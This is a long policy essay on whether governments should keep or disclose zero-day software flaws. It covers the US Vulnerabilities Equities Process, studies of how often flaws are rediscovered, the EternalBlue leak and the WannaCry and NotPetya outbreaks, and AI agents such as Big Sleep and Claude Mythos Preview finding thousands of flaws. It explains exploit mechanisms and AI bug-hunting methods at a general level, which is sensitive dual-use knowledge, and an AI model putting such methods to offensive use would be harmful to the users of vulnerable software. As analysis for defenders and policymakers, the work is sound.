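# Keeping or disclosing zero-day vulnerabilities now that AI can find them

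## The choice governments face, and the first US rules for making it (to early 2017)

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Intelligence services, armed forces and police look for or buy these flaws to get into other people's computers and phones. A government that holds one can keep it secret and use it, or tell the maker, who will normally fix it for everyone. Officials call keeping a flaw secret "retaining" or "restricting" it, while critics tend to call it "stockpiling". In the United States, an interagency procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) has governed this choice since about 2010. Few people outside government had heard of the VEP before April 2014, when researchers found the Heartbleed flaw.

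### What a zero-day is, and why agencies want them

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free code library that millions of websites used to encrypt their traffic. To check that a connection was still alive, a browser could send the server a short message and state its length, and the server would send the same text back. But the server never checked the stated length. Someone could send one word, claim it was thousands of characters long, and get back the word plus whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the private keys used for the site's encryption.

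That missing check was the vulnerability. A program that sends the false message and collects the results is an exploit. The vulnerability was a zero-day until OpenSSL's maintainers learned of it. It had been in the code for years when Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it independently, within days of each other. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) treats this as a model case of rediscovery. Telling the maintainers was disclosure. They then issued a patch, a change to the code that added the check, but it protected only the servers on which somebody installed it.

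Much of the appeal of zero-days is that they may be the only way into a target that installs its patches and trains its staff. Most attacks don't need them. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, reports that plenty of machines go unpatched and that most attacks use flaws that are already public. Many others rely on a deceptive email and need no flaw at all. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, used four zero-days in Microsoft software. Zero-days can also give spies quiet access that lasts for years. Police have a related problem with encrypted devices that they possess but cannot read. The FBI reportedly paid about $1 million for a technique to unlock one iPhone, and many people suspect that the technique was a zero-day.

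The choice is hard because a government's targets and its own citizens often run the same software. In the Second World War, the Allies could read Germany's Enigma traffic without weakening their own cipher machine, SIGABA, because the two were separate devices. Today a hostile country's foreign ministry and a hospital in Ohio may run the same version of Windows. If the US government keeps a flaw secret so it can read the ministry's files, the hospital also stays open to attack by any criminal or other state that finds the flaw or steals the details.

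The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US electronic spying, approached this choice with an idea it called NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". If only the United States can exploit a weakness, leaving it open puts Americans at little risk. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, gave the example of a weakness in encryption that still takes four acres of Cray supercomputers to exploit. The reasoning is sound when an attack requires that much computing power, or physical access to cables that rivals cannot reach, but much weaker when it requires only skill. An attacker could exploit Heartbleed, for example, with one malformed message. Other states also become more skilled, as the NSA remarked in a 2012 memo that later leaked.

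The NOBUS assumption is weakest for a flaw that an agency has bought, because the seller also knows it and may sell it again. One research team told Ablon and Bogart that brokers had resold its exploits to several parties. Sellers who license an exploit to a single customer can do little to enforce the terms. The assumption fails completely once someone copies the agency's files.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process and the fight to read it

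The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) took shape between 2008 and 2010. In Washington, "equities" means the interests that different agencies have in a decision, here attacking other people's systems and defending one's own. The VEP's full title, quoted in the *Order re Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2016) from a later court case, suggests that it covered industrial control systems as well as commercial and government information technology. The policy told agencies how to handle and report flaws in the software that they and their contractors used.

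Bloomberg News then reported that the government had known of the Heartbleed flaw and exploited it for two years, according to a later Courthouse News article. The NSA denied this on Twitter. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, also denied it in a statement that described an interagency process for deciding when to share flaws with developers.

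On 28 April 2014 Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, explained the thinking behind that process in a White House blog post, *Heartbleed* (2014). He wrote that disclosure was in the national interest in the majority of cases, and that a huge stockpile of secret flaws would not be. But disclosure could also throw away intelligence that might stop a terrorist attack or the theft of intellectual property, or that might lead to worse flaws that hackers were already using. When an agency proposed to hold a flaw back for a time, Daniel wanted answers to nine questions:

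- How far do the core of the internet, other critical infrastructure, the economy and national security systems rely on the software?
- How serious is the risk if the flaw stays unpatched?
- What damage could a hostile state or a criminal group do with it?
- Would the government notice if somebody else were using it?
- How badly does the government need the intelligence?
- Could it get the same intelligence in another way?
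- Could it use the flaw briefly and then disclose it?
- How likely is somebody else to find it?
- Is a patch, or some other way of limiting the damage, possible?

The Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith called the statement "admirable" that same evening, in *Thoughts on White House Statement on Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2014). It was a real step for a government that had said almost nothing on the subject. Daniel described the process as "biased toward" disclosure, but he gave the questions no weights and wrote that there were no hard and fast rules, so an outsider could not tell from the list how any case would be decided.

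The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, therefore asked for the policy itself. EFF says it filed a Freedom of Information Act request on 6 May 2014 and sued ODNI and the NSA on 1 July. The government first said the process was too secret for it to release even a word. In December, ODNI (2014) released three redacted documents. SC Magazine reported that they included a page of "highlights" from 2010 but not the policy. EFF pointed out that nothing in them seemed to be newer than 2010, although Daniel had written in spring 2014 of "re-invigorated" efforts.

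The government released the policy text in September 2015 with heavy redactions, which The Register (2015) mocked. It had removed every mention of "offensive" use, arguing that even admitting to such use would damage national security. That position was hard to defend because, as EFF showed, two of the words removed from the first page were already public in a 2008 White House directive, NSPD-54. In January 2016 the government relented and released a nearly complete version, which EFF welcomed as the end of a "charade". In March Judge Richard Seeborg allowed the remaining redactions, including the names of small offices that took part in decisions, Courthouse News reported.

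Meanwhile the NSA had published one statistic, that it disclosed 91% of the flaws it found. This is hard to interpret without knowing the total or how serious the other 9% were. In 2017 Herr and colleagues could still find little systematic information about how many flaws the government held or what types they were.

### Are flaws sparse or dense?

When an agency discloses a flaw, how much safer people become depends on how many other flaws remain. Ablon and Bogart summarise a 2014 disagreement between two security experts about how common flaws are. Dan Geer held that they were sparse enough for the US government to corner the market by buying them up. Bruce Schneier thought they were plentiful, which would mean that two parties searching the same program seldom find the same ones.

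Suppose a program has 20 usable flaws, and the United States and a rival have each found ten by searching at random. They would have about five in common, so the United States would destroy about half of the rival's collection by disclosing all ten of its own. If the program had 2,000 flaws, the two collections of ten would have nothing in common about 95% of the time. The United States would then lose ten tools by disclosing them, and the rival would usually lose none. Users would gain little, since the rival could still get in.

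Real searches are not random, which complicates the argument. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that when somebody publishes a flaw in one part of a program, others rush to look for more in the same part. People who use the same tools also tend to find the same flaws. Both habits produce overlap even where flaws are dense. A count of reported flaws does not settle the matter either, because it includes only those that somebody has found. Researchers can at least try to measure overlap, which bears directly on Daniel's question about how likely somebody else is to find the same flaw.

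### Two attempts to measure rediscovery

Ablon and Bogart studied records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, all from one private research group to which they gave the cover name BUSBY. Some of the group's members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so Ablon and Bogart treated the collection as a stand-in for a state's own arsenal. BUSBY withheld about 20 to 30 more exploits as too sensitive.

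To estimate a yearly rate of rediscovery, they imagined an owner who reviews the stock every 365 days and throws out whatever has become public. The median share thrown out was 5.76%, usually quoted as 5.7%, but it varied widely from year to year, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points. The result also depends heavily on the time between reviews. With a review every 90 days, the median was 0.87%. With no review until the end of the fourteen years, about 40% of the collection had become public.

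Ablon and Bogart estimated how long flaws stay secret using 127 exploits with a known date of discovery. Many of these were still secret when the data ended in March 2016, so their full lifetimes were unknown. To account for this, they fitted a survival curve and extended it, as medical statisticians do when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The estimated average life was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84. A quarter of the exploits lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. No feature they tested, such as the type of flaw or whether the code was open to inspection, reliably predicted how long an exploit lasted, though with so few cases they might well have missed a real difference.

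Herr, Schneier and Morris instead used the public databases in which developers log reported flaws, and counted how often two different parties had reported the same one. In their first version, from July 2017, they covered more than 4,300 flaws and put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year. People still tend to quote that figure, but it was too high. Google's automatic testing system had filed some of the apparent duplicates in the Chrome records, and in other cases one person had reported the same flaw twice. The October 2017 revision lowered the overall rate to 12.7%.

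| Software | Serious flaws examined | Reported by more than one party | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The revised rate is still more than double RAND's. Most of the gap probably comes from the kinds of flaw involved. BUSBY's people were specialists who built working exploits for government customers. The flaws in the Chrome and Android records came from anyone who looked for them, including people seeking rewards from companies, and many of those flaws were presumably easier to find. Herr and colleagues concede they cannot say how far their rates apply to an intelligence agency's stock. In the July version, they had applied the rates to an outside estimate of the NSA's holdings and suggested that rediscovery might account for up to a third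 of the zero-days detected in use each year, but they cut that calculation from the revision.

Both methods also miss cases. Herr and colleagues could detect a second discovery only between the first report and the patch, because people have little reason to report a flaw again once a patch is out. More than 60% of the rediscoveries they recorded in Chrome and Android came within a month. Some records were also incomplete. OpenSSL's list only one finder for Heartbleed, so the count omits the best-known rediscovery. Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw as found only when it became public. If Russian or Chinese intelligence had found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet, the flaw would still appear in the data as undiscovered.

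That gap is serious because a government most needs to know how much rival secret stockpiles overlap. Ablon and Bogart used the overlap with public discoveries as a substitute, and they admit that the assumption behind this is weak. Secret stockpiles might overlap more than this, because secret searchers want similar flaws and use similar methods, or less, because an agency with a few good flaws in one product has little need to look for more.

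### What a yearly rate means for a flaw kept for years

Agencies can hold flaws for a long time, so a small yearly risk adds up. Let *p* be the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw in any one year. The chance that nobody does is 1 − *p* for one year and (1 − *p*)^*t* for *t* years, if the risk stays the same from year to year. The chance that somebody else has the flaw after *t* years is therefore:

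1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*

| Yearly chance, *p* | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 6% | 16% | 25% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, revised) | 13% | 33% | 49% |
| 20% (top of their July range) | 20% | 49% | 67% |

At the lowest rate, a flaw kept for five years is probably still known only to the agency that kept it. At the highest rate, an agency that still assumed "nobody but us" (NOBUS) would be wrong two times in three.

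RAND's own data, however, do not fit the 5.7% a year in the top row. On its survival curve, half of the exploits had become public after 5.07 years, twice the share that rate would predict. If the risk is constant, an average life of 6.9 years implies about 13.5% a year, close to the revised figure from Herr and colleagues. The 5.7% may be lower partly because it is a median, which plays down years with many discoveries. The survival analysis also left out flaws that disappeared when programmers rewrote the code and flaws whose status was uncertain, which makes public discovery look more common among the rest. The two teams worked so differently that the match with the Chrome and Android records may be partly luck. Even so, 5.7% looks like a poor basis for planning to keep a flaw for five years.

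The risk of rediscovery grows with the number of flaws a government keeps. If it keeps 50, and others have a 5.7% chance of finding each one within a year, independent of the rest, the chance that they find at least one in that year is about 95%.

Neither team thought its figures settled the policy. Ablon and Bogart observed that low overlap could mean that flaws are dense or that they are very hard to find, and that both readings give some support to keeping them. They also noted the opposing view that any chance of an adversary finding the same flaw is too much when the consequences are severe. Trey Herr was firmer, telling CyberScoop that if the rate was as high as his team had found, agencies should keep fewer flaws or put those they kept under "more aggressive scrutiny". He was speaking of the July figures, but the revision repeats the call for a more rigorous look at the harms of secrecy.

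The formula does not include the risk of theft. Independent discovery reveals flaws one at a time, but a thief who copies an agency's files gets the whole collection at once, including working exploits. The NSA had already lost control of some of its tools, including a Windows exploit code-named EternalBlue.

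## EternalBlue, WannaCry and the rules published after them

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in SMB, the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files and printers. An attacker could run code on a vulnerable machine by sending it the right messages, without the user opening a file or clicking on anything. That made the exploit suitable for a worm, a program that breaks into one computer and then attacks every other computer it can reach from there.

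### From secret tool to worm

In *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, Schneier quotes a Washington Post report that the NSA used EternalBlue "for more than five years", and infers that the agency found the flaw after the VEP began in 2010. The Post also described how useful the exploit was and how much NSA staff worried that somebody else might use it. They had good reason, since many American national security and infrastructure systems ran the vulnerable software.

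In mid-2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the NSA. How the group got them is still not public. Fortune (2017) reported that many people believed the group was a front for the Russian government, but nobody has publicly proved it. Once the NSA knew that EternalBlue had been stolen, it told Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. Microsoft's bulletin, *MS17-010* (2017), described the worst of the flaws as allowing an attacker to run code remotely. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers posted EternalBlue online.

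WannaCry appeared four weeks later, on 12 May. This ransomware used EternalBlue to spread, encrypted the files on each computer it reached, and demanded $300 to $600 in Bitcoin to unlock them. The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) says it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, while other counts run to 300,000 computers and 150 countries. WannaCry was written to shut down if it got an answer from a particular web address, and a security researcher limited the damage by registering that address the same evening. The US government later blamed North Korea for the attack.

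WannaCry badly affected Britain's National Health Service (NHS), although nobody had aimed it there. The worm disrupted 81 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England, according to audit figures reported by the security company Tripwire. Another 603 NHS organisations, 595 of them family doctors' practices, reported infections. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, cites an estimate of more than 19,000 cancelled appointments in a week. In five areas, patients had to travel further to reach an emergency department.

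NotPetya started in Ukraine on 27 June, through a hijacked update to a tax program, and hit ministries, banks, newspapers and electricity firms before spreading to companies around the world. It disproved a prediction that Derek Manky of the security firm Fortinet had made to Reuters on 15 May, that WannaCry was probably the "high-water mark" for the stolen tools. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. In 2018 Tom Bossert, the former White House homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired an official estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage. The government did not publish its method, so the figure is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The United States and Britain both blamed the Russian military.

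### How much of the harm came from secrecy

Two days after WannaCry broke out, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments that stockpile software flaws. His blog post, *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, compared the theft of EternalBlue to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. He wanted a "Digital Geneva Convention", an international agreement that would oblige governments to report flaws to software makers.

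The NSA's defenders said the agency had warned Microsoft and a patch had been out for two months, Reuters reported in Fortune's *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017). They considered the people who published the tools and the people who did not install the patch more directly to blame. James Lewis, a former US official, thought the NSA should be embarrassed by its leaks but that "hobbling" it would make nobody safer.

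The defenders are right that the immediate cause was a failure to install the patch. WannaCry struck 59 days after the patch came out, and Smith himself conceded that customers cannot protect themselves unless they update. The Russian security firm Kaspersky Lab estimated that about 98% of the infected machines it could see ran Windows 7, which the March patch covered. NHS Digital, the NHS's technology body, sent critical alerts about patching two months before the attack, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS trusts were warned about WannaCry cyber attack, NAO report finds*. But the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether trusts complied. The National Audit Office found that the department had received a warning about cyberattacks a year before the attack and did not formally respond with a written report until July 2017.

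Installing a patch can be hard, though. A hospital may need to test it against scanners and old clinical software first, and Smith accepted that updates could be "a formidable practical challenge". Users of Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014, had no generally available patch until the WannaCry outbreak was under way. Patching also didn't fully protect against NotPetya, which used EternalBlue but also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others. It could therefore spread from one unpatched computer to patched ones on the same network.

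The theft did a different kind of harm, because the Shadow Brokers gave attackers code that professionals had already made reliable. Without it, some skilled attackers might still have built their own exploit from the March update, since any patch gives clues to the flaw it fixes, but the release saved them the work. An agency can also lose exclusive use of a tool without a theft. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used versions of NSA tools by March 2016, more than a year before the Good Friday release. One of the tools exploited a related SMB flaw that Microsoft fixed in the same March 2017 update. Symantec thought the group might have observed an NSA attack and copied the tools from it, in which case the NSA lost its "nobody but us" advantage simply by using them.

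The NSA's secrecy mattered because it left users little time to patch. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, for example, users would have had about five years to install the patch, and every new copy of Windows would have included it. Windows XP would also have received it as a routine update. The Shadow Brokers could still have stolen the exploit, but it would have worked on far fewer machines by 2017. Some machines would still have been unpatched, so secrecy cannot account for all the damage. The benefits of earlier disclosure also have to be weighed against whatever the NSA learned by using the flaw in those five years, and outsiders cannot judge what that was worth.

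The warning to Microsoft does count in the NSA's favour. In *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, Schneier credits it with preventing "a true disaster", because without it the Shadow Brokers would have released an exploit that no existing patch could stop. But the warning depended on the NSA finding out about the theft, and the Shadow Brokers had been advertising the stolen tools for months. A thief who kept quiet could have gone on using EternalBlue without the NSA or Microsoft knowing.

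Smith's missile comparison fits the theft of EternalBlue better than the decision to keep it secret. Storing a missile does not weaken anybody's defences, but keeping EternalBlue secret meant leaving the flaw it exploited unpatched in hospitals' computers. Ari Schwartz, who had worked on these questions in the Obama White House, concluded that governments could no longer expect to keep flaws "for very long". How long they keep them depends partly on procedure, and the Trump administration published a new one in November 2017.

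### The charter of November 2017

The new VEP charter set up an Equities Review Board with members from ten bodies: the departments of Defense, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Treasury, Energy and Commerce, plus the CIA, ODNI and the White House budget office. The NSA sits on it as part of the Defense Department and also runs the secretariat. The National Security Council (NSC), the president's coordinating body for security policy, oversees the process. A case goes through it like this:

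1. An agency finds a flaw that is new and not publicly known. It sends the secretariat a description of the flaw and the affected products as soon as it can, with a recommendation to disclose or restrict.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with an interest have five business days to agree or object. If one objects, it has seven business days to seek a consensus with the submitting agency and the secretariat.
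4. If they fail, the case goes to the board, which meets monthly or sooner if it must. The board votes if its members cannot agree.
5. An agency that disputes the result can contest it, which sends the case up to the NSC. If nobody contests it, the decision is final.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the submitting agency normally tells the maker within seven business days. It then checks whether the maker is fixing the flaw with enough urgency.

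If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year until it chooses to disclose the flaw or the flaw becomes public or is fixed. If the government learns that criminals or another state are exploiting the flaw, members have one business day to reconsider. The board can also choose an option between full disclosure and full secrecy, such as limiting how agencies use a flaw or sharing information about it with only a few organisations.

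The criteria cover most of Michael Daniel's questions from 2014 and, like them, are not weighted. Under the charter, officials also consider how the government's relations with industry and other countries would be affected if its knowledge of the flaw were revealed. Disclosure is the default unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in keeping the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

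This was a real gain in openness, but much of the procedure was not new. The 2010 version already had a review board and deadlines, but agencies did not follow it. According to Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, Daniel says only the NSA reviewed its flaws between 2010 and 2013, and it did so internally without bringing cases to the NSC. If the Post's dates are right, those were probably EternalBlue's early years. Under a working annual review, other agencies would have had several chances to argue for disclosing the flaw it exploited, but there is no public record that they had any.

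### What the charter leaves out

The largest gap in the rules concerns flaws that the government buys. A flaw is exempt from review if its seller insists on a nondisclosure agreement, or if a foreign partner supplies it under an agreement with similar terms. Agencies must still report exempt flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many they have.

The exemption for purchases is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the process. As Zetter Zero Day points out, a seller wants a nondisclosure agreement when the sale is not exclusive and it hopes to sell the same flaw again. The board therefore never reviews some of the flaws that other buyers are most likely to have. The government has a practical reason for the exemption, since sellers might refuse to deal with a buyer who could soon make their product worthless by disclosing the flaw. But that is a reason to pay more for exclusive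 rights or to buy fewer flaws. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile*, a 2024 law review article, also singles out purchasing as a source of risk, and includes WannaCry and NotPetya among its examples of what can go wrong.

Outsiders also cannot see how the board reaches its decisions. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden complained that the public does not know how often agencies with offensive missions outvote those with defensive ones, or how often an appeal decides the outcome. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, doubts that anyone can score the risks reliably. She says even Microsoft struggles to find out how many medical devices or bank machines contain a given piece of its code.

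The charter is also only policy, so any president can change it. Senators Ron Johnson and Brian Schatz worked on a bill in 2017 to put the process into law, but Congress did not pass it. Congress has required only that the intelligence agencies report on the process and tell its intelligence committees of any changes. Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, said in early 2025 that he could "easily imagine" the Trump administration making secrecy the default. By September 2026, in *After the Flood*, he and Daniel (2026) were calling for changes to the VEP because AI was finding so many flaws.

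The reporting law has produced one public count. The single-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) states that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws the board had kept in earlier years. The law also calls for the number of disclosed flaws that had since been patched, but ODNI answered that the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. This is odd, because under the charter, the agency that discloses a flaw should follow up with the product's maker.

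Readers cannot tell from the 39 disclosures whether the process favours disclosure without knowing how many flaws the board kept. They can still roughly check the government's older claim that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. If that held for the 29 new flaws, the board kept about three others that year. At that rate, the ten older flaws it released would equal more than three years of additions to the stock. That is possible if the board was clearing a backlog or had handled many more flaws in the past, but it could also have been keeping more than one in ten. The board might have released the ten because somebody else had started using them, which would be some evidence of rediscovery, but ODNI gave no reasons. The law called for public figures going back to 2018, but the 2023 figures seem to be the only ones published.

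### Other governments' rules

Britain's process is the closest to the American one. GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, described it publicly in 2018, with disclosure as the default. Since 2022 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge from outside the agency, has overseen it. The VEP has no equivalent overseer. China regulates the people who find and fix flaws. Since September 2021, companies that make network products have had to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them, often before a patch exists. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, in 2023 that the ministry passes these reports to China's main civilian intelligence service. The maker can still fix the flaw, but the state may be able to use it first. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has also required makers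 to report flaws, but only those that attackers are already exploiting. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a maker must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report on a 14-day deadline. These reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Before the law passed, security experts warned in an open letter that such reporting would create a collection of unpatched flaws that spies could misuse or steal. The Act does not require a government to disclose a flaw that it found itself.

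### The leaks of 2025 and 2026

Neither of the two most recent cases is known to involve theft from a government's own files. In October 2025 Peter Williams, former general manager of Trenchant, pleaded guilty in a US federal court to two counts of stealing trade secrets. Trenchant is a division of the defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the United States and some of its allies. According to the Justice Department, Williams took at least eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker, who promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The broker advertises the Russian government as a customer. The plea establishes the theft and the sale, but the public still does not know which products the exploits attacked or who used them. If US agencies bought the same tools under nondisclosure agreements, the VEP would not have reviewed the flaws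 behind them.

The other case is less certain. In 2026 Google researchers described Coruna, a toolkit that could silently install malware on an iPhone when its owner visited a website containing the code. It had five complete attack methods and used 23 flaws, according to WIRED, quoted in Schneier (2026). Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the phone-security company iVerify, told WIRED that the code resembled modules that others had publicly attributed to the US government. He thought it "very likely" that these were American tools, now in the hands of adversaries and criminals. Two anonymous former L3Harris employees then told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna.

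There is good evidence that the toolkit exists and is sophisticated. The resemblance in the code and the two anonymous sources are fairly good evidence that it is American, but not proof. The evidence that Coruna leaked through a Trenchant employee's sale to Russia is weaker, and Schneier presents the idea as TechCrunch's speculation. Nobody has said publicly whether the VEP board considered any of the 23 flaws.

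## What AI systems have found, and what attackers have done with it (2024-2026)

Before 2024, people found new flaws mainly by reading code closely or by fuzzing, which is feeding a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for a crash. Fuzzing costs little and can run day and night, but it reaches some parts of a program much more easily than others. Expert readers find flaws that fuzzers miss, but they are scarce and slow. RAND and Herr's team measured rediscovery rates in that period, and those rates may be out of date now that language models can do much of the expert's reading.

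### How an agent looks for a flaw

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives an unusually full account of one such system, which the makers of the Firefox browser built in early 2026. It works roughly like this:

1. Mozilla starts many copies of the agent on separate virtual machines and points each at one file of source code. The instruction amounts to: there is a bug in here, find it and build a test case.
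2. The model reads the code and forms a guess about how it could go wrong.
3. It writes an input that should trigger the fault and runs it in Firefox. A checking tool called AddressSanitizer reports any improper use of memory.
4. If the fault doesn't appear, the guess is worth little and the agent can drop it. If it does, the agent writes a report, and Mozilla's staff remove duplicates, judge the severity and fix the code.

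The third step made the method work. In Mozilla's earlier trials, models such as GPT-4 read code without running anything and raised too many false alarms to be useful.

One of the published bugs shows how reading code can find flaws that fuzzing misses. Firefox stored a number describing table rows in a 16-bit field, whose maximum value is 65,535, and normally capped larger values. Setting rowspan=0 bypassed the cap, so a table with enough rows overflowed the field. Fuzzers missed this for years, presumably because random inputs almost never combine that setting with so many rows. A model that reads the code can find the exception to the cap and construct a table that triggers the overflow.

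### Big Sleep and a flaw that attackers already had

Big Sleep is an AI agent from Google's Project Zero security team and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. Google Project Zero (2024) announced Big Sleep's first real-world find, an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The team reported the flaw to SQLite's developers in early October 2024, and they fixed it the same day. Google's researchers could not find it again by fuzzing, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*.

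A second SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, matters more for governments. In July 2025, Google said that when Big Sleep found the flaw, it was "only known to threat actors" and at risk of being exploited (The Record, *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*). SQLite's developers patched it before the attackers could use it. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said he believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly stopped such an attempt (iTnews, *Google's Big Sleep security AI agent foils bug exploitation*).

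If Google is right, a defender's AI found a flaw that somebody was secretly holding and made it useless to them. RAND's researchers had no way to observe such an overlap. The case is limited evidence about chance rediscovery, though, because Google must have had some information about the attackers to know they had the flaw, and its researchers may have used that information to decide where to search. Google has not named the attackers, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were criminals or a state. Google also announced a first batch of 20 Big Sleep finds that summer, but that count does not show how many of the flaws someone else already held.

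### The AI Cyber Challenge

Nobody knows how many naturally occurring flaws a search has missed. DARPA, the US military's research agency, avoided this problem by planting flaws in real open-source programs and holding a contest for teams to build systems that would find and fix them. *SoK* (2026), a later analysis of the contest, says the systems worked without any human help on projects written in C and Java. Points depended heavily on patching quickly, and also on how well a system analysed bug reports.

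DARPA published the semifinal results in August 2024 (DARPA, 2024) and the results of the final a year later (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025).

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
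| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The last percentages are calculated from DARPA's counts. The 68% in the final is a share of all 63 flaws, though DARPA describes it as a share of those "identified". Most of the year's progress came from finding more flaws. The systems were already fairly good at patching the ones they found.

The final covered 54 million lines of code. Teams submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes and spent about $152 per task attempted, whether or not they found a flaw. That cost is small compared with the price of expert labour, although a task required much less than producing a reliable exploit of the kind that agencies buy. The 18 real flaws included one that the program's maintainers found and patched at the same time, a small example of rediscovery.

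All seven finalists agreed to release their systems as open source, and four did so on the day of the results, so attackers can run them too. DARPA and its partner agency added $1.4 million in prizes for using the systems on important real software, and the teams had found 83 more flaws by March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The numbers rose much further in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic (2026), an AI company, announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The flaws included a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a video library. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that is "strikingly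 capable" at security tasks.

An agency that held a flaw everyone else had missed for 27 years would have had good reason to think it safe to keep rather than disclose. Those 27 years are now weaker evidence that others will keep missing it, because earlier searchers did not have AI tools.

Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, so they could fix their own software first. By late May they had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries and predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

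Firefox is the best-documented case. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in version 148. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that version 150, two releases later, fixed 271 flaws found by Anthropic's later model, Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 security bugs in total in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. One of the bugs fixed that month was 20 years old. Mozilla had improved its own system between the two releases, so the new model does not account for the whole increase.

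Few of the 180 high-rated bugs would have been enough on their own for a spy to take over a computer. Mozilla gives that rating when a bug produces a dangerous kind of memory error that a user could trigger by normal browsing, and it generally doesn't build an exploit to check whether an attacker could use the bug. Firefox also runs websites inside a sandbox, a restricted process, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws. Mozilla's logs recorded the model repeatedly trying one route out of the sandbox that engineers had already closed.

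Mozilla's engineers drew the hopeful conclusion that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can eventually find them all. The number of defects is surely finite, but the Firefox results also fit Schneier's older view that flaws are dense, since years of fuzzing and expert review had left hundreds in one of the most closely examined programs in the world. The next searches will help show whether the supply will run out soon, and Mozilla says it has not found them all yet.

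### From finding to patching

After a model finds a flaw, someone still has to confirm it, report it and fix it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for its own scans of open-source software, and the figures below are as of 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
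| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw before review. The firms upheld 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, and a patch in the source code still has to reach users' machines.

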